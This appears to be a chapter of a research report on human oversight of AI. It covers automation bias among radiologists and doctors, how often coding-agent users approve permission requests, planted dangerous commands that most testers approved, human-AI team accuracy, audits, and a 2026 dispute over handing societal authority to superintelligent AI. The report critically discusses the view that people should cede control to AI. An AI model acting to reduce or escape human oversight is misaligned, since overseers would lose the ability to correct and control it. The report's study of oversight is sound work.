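Findings about how people behave when using narrow AI tools should carry over to more capable AI better than findings about how much harm results. Radiologists searched less when a tool had marked nothing, and some felt more confident with AI even though they were no more accurate. Neither reaction seems specific to X-rays. The amount of harm depends on the system and the task, so it could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

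### Five differences from a mammography tool

| | Mammography tool | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| How often it errs | Researchers can measure the rate on one task | The rate varies by task, and errors can build up over many steps |
| How easily a person can check an output | A reader can judge the same image in about a minute | Running a program may take seconds, but checking a long analysis may take days |
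| Whether the truth later emerges | Usually, through tissue samples or interval cancers | At once if a program crashes, perhaps never for advice on strategy |
| How persuasive the output is | A box and a score | Fluent arguments, often with sources |
| Whether people still practise the task | Readers still look at most images | Some people mainly review work that AI has done |

Long tasks make a low error rate less reassuring. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so real results may be much better. But at 99.99% per step, only about one 100-step task in 100 contains an error, which is roughly how often a screening reader sees a cancer. The overseer then has the same problem of staying alert for something rare.

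AI output can be easier to check than it is in radiology, or far harder. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a radiologist has no such quick test for a shadow on an image. Checking a long legal analysis may take as much expertise as writing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more when an output was harder to verify, so deference may be greatest where errors are hardest to find.

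People may also never find out whether an AI's advice was good. If a company follows the advice and does badly, nobody knows how it would have done otherwise, so its managers can't learn when to trust the AI, however long they use it.

Language models can also generate arguments for their answers. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, confident language increases deference, but found no study that tested this directly.

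The last difference may matter most for skill. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Programmers who only review such code are closer to Bainbridge's plant operators than radiologists are, because a radiologist still has to read the image. In the randomised trial with software engineers, those with AI help learned less about the library they were using.

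Some of the lost skill may turn out to be unnecessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, they could fix many complications without opening it. But those surgeons had replaced one way of operating with another and could still see whether an operation was going well. Someone who stops doing a task and only approves the results doesn't automatically gain a new skill.

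### Doctors who get wrong answers from language models

Experiments with doctors are the closest comparison to the radiology studies. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

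Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. But the comparison group received error-free advice rather than no advice, so the gap doesn't isolate the harm from wrong advice. The best-known mammography experiment has the same limitation.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also collected doctors' unaided answers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper allow a full breakdown.

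| Doctor's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the language model was wrong, doctors gave up 17 of 48 correct answers, or 35%. In the lung pathology trial, the equivalent figure was at least 31%. Wrong answers from language models may therefore be no more misleading than those from specialised tools, although both samples are small.

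The sources seem to have mattered a great deal. Doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The sources may have persuaded them, or doctors who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

The table also shows that the model was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. Doctors who accepted every answer would have scored higher than the doctors in the study, who rejected 61 right answers that would have corrected their mistakes. But these were written questions, so the doctors couldn't examine a patient and get information the model didn't have.

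Doctors can also agree with a wrong AI without deferring to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions for every consultation but displayed them in only about half. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% where they couldn't.

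About 70% of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway, because the doctors and the assistant found the same cases hard. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. Overall, doctors with the assistant included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the comparison group, though that group wasn't allowed to look anything up.

### What people approve when an agent asks

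Coding agents write code, read files and run commands, and many can ask the user's permission first. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

Planted errors are a better test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

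The results also call for caution because the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and because Anthropic published them to justify no longer asking most users to approve each action. Still, the testers missed an obvious danger about six times out of seven, and the artificial conditions seem unlikely to explain all of those misses.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, a much higher rate than for permission requests. Plans come up less often, and a user can compare a plan with what they wanted even if they couldn't carry it out themselves. Some rejections must be changes of mind, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors.

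People supervise AI differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But some interruptions may only add an instruction, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, so we can't tell from these figures whether they catch a larger share of errors.

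People who carefully review an AI agent's code may still approve its actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code, so even a perfect code review could miss it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users are both more likely to hear about problems and more used to clicking through approval prompts. The survey sample wasn't representative, and the results relied on self-reports.

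Oversight involves more than approving requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who oversee an agent by configuring it, planning the task, and then checking its work. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. The second worry involves both deskilling and deference, because a developer who no longer understands the program has little basis for rejecting a change to it.

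### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Someone who oversees a more accurate system can make its results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one task described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

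This result might apply only to older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same researchers have since found a loss with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

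Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone, so the loss is less certain than the gain. The benchmark is also slightly too high, because choosing the better partner after seeing the results favours whichever one got lucky. Even so, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials that point the same way, one of patient management and one of diagnosis. In both, language models helped doctors, but the doctor and the model together did not clearly outperform the model alone.

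The arithmetic of deference explains why this happens. To improve on a more accurate AI, people need to learn where it fails.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments gave people no chance to learn this. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions that showed participants the correct answers. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, teams tended to beat the better partner (g = 0.3, although the interval was −0.18 to 0.48). When people received explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31).

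None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so feedback may not explain the difference. If it does, experiments without feedback would underestimate what a person could add in jobs where the correct answer soon becomes known. They would be a better guide to jobs where it doesn't.

### A conference that tests whether authors understand their papers

Most oversight rules assume that the person in charge understands the work. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has decided to check for that understanding. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and they worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

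For the 2027 STOC conference, authors may use AI but must submit a 20-to-30-minute video explaining each paper. A human author must present it on screen. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Papers are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

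The video tests the person directly, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not do. But an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. Someone might also explain the main idea well without being able to find a mistake in the details. A short live interview about a randomly chosen step of the proof would be harder to fake, though it would take more of the reviewers' time.

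Time is already a problem because STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching one 25-minute video for each would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which the organisers expect to be most useful when someone suspects that authors don't understand their AI-generated paper. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it's too early to know whether the videos expose such authors.

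### How oversight should change

A pessimist can argue that radiology is close to a best case for human control, and people reading scans still missed more cancers when the tool missed them. By this argument, people who supervise hours of an agent's work on unfamiliar material should do worse. The testers who approved plainly dangerous commands fit that prediction.

This argument is stronger for attention than for skill, because the medical evidence of lasting skill loss is limited. The argument is also incomplete, because newer systems can be easier to oversee in some ways. Programmers can test code immediately, and the dermatology doctors resisted a language model's errors about as well as pathologists resisted a specialised AI's.

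People who favor workflow design can point to MASAI, where patients did well although most had one human reader instead of two. An institution may not need everyone to be alert all the time if it directs human effort to where it is most useful. For coding agents, that could mean asking people to judge the plan and any step they can't undo, instead of hundreds of small requests.

Some evidence from outside medicine supports this. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in teams where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other differences between the experiments might explain the improvement. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, over half of the answers were about agents having clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

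But screening programmes can tell whether a workflow is good by counting cancers. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and follow-up for interval cancers to show that its design was safe. A company whose agent does a different job every day has nothing comparable to count, and it may replace the agent before a long study could finish. The medical evidence shows that good design can work, but a company that copied the design without the measurement would not know whether it was working.

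A third position is that people should stop overruling individual decisions wherever AI is more accurate, and instead set limits on what it may do and audit samples of its work. The team studies provide the strongest support for this. Anthropic's experiment also supports it, because an automated check let through 116 of the planted commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. If people miss nearly everything that the software misses, asking them to approve each action adds little protection.

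Audits can take a lot of time. If an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an AI makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 cases therefore requires checking about 3,000 cases and finding none. At 50 mammograms an hour, that takes 60 hours. For pieces of software that each take an hour to review, it takes 3,000 hours. A new version of the AI may require a new audit.

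The auditors must also be able to judge the work without relying on the AI, so this position still needs skilled people, though fewer of them.

Accuracy isn't always the right standard, either. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. The user is the authority on what they want, even if the agent is a far better programmer.

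The case for audits seems strongest when decisions are frequent and reversible and their results can be measured. Audits protect much less well against rare disasters, because they may find the error only after the damage is done. Firm limits matter more there, and even a human check that usually fails may be worth keeping if nobody relies on it as the main safeguard.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

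In November 2026, AI company leaders had a similar argument about much larger decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show that the cars are safer.

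Leaders of rival companies rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Mills also cites Amodei's earlier remarks that society should hand some "life-critical" decisions to AI but keep people in charge of many others, even if people decide less well.

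Amodei accused rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Castro suggests the leaders may disagree less in practice than their statements imply, since all their companies sell products that automate more and more work.

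The distinction between governing a task and completing it is useful, but the boundary can move without anyone deciding to hand over control. Within six months, Denmark's screening programme widened the group of women whose scans had a single human reader. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval about twice as often as new users do. Each change may be sensible, but a series of them could leave people formally in charge of decisions they no longer examine.

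The comparison with self-driving cars also has a limit. Crashes per million miles can show whether software drives better than people, because almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad. No such figure would exist if a government let AI set its budget, since people disagree about what the money is for. Nobody could show that the AI's choices were more accurate than people's, so the best argument for deferring to it would not apply.
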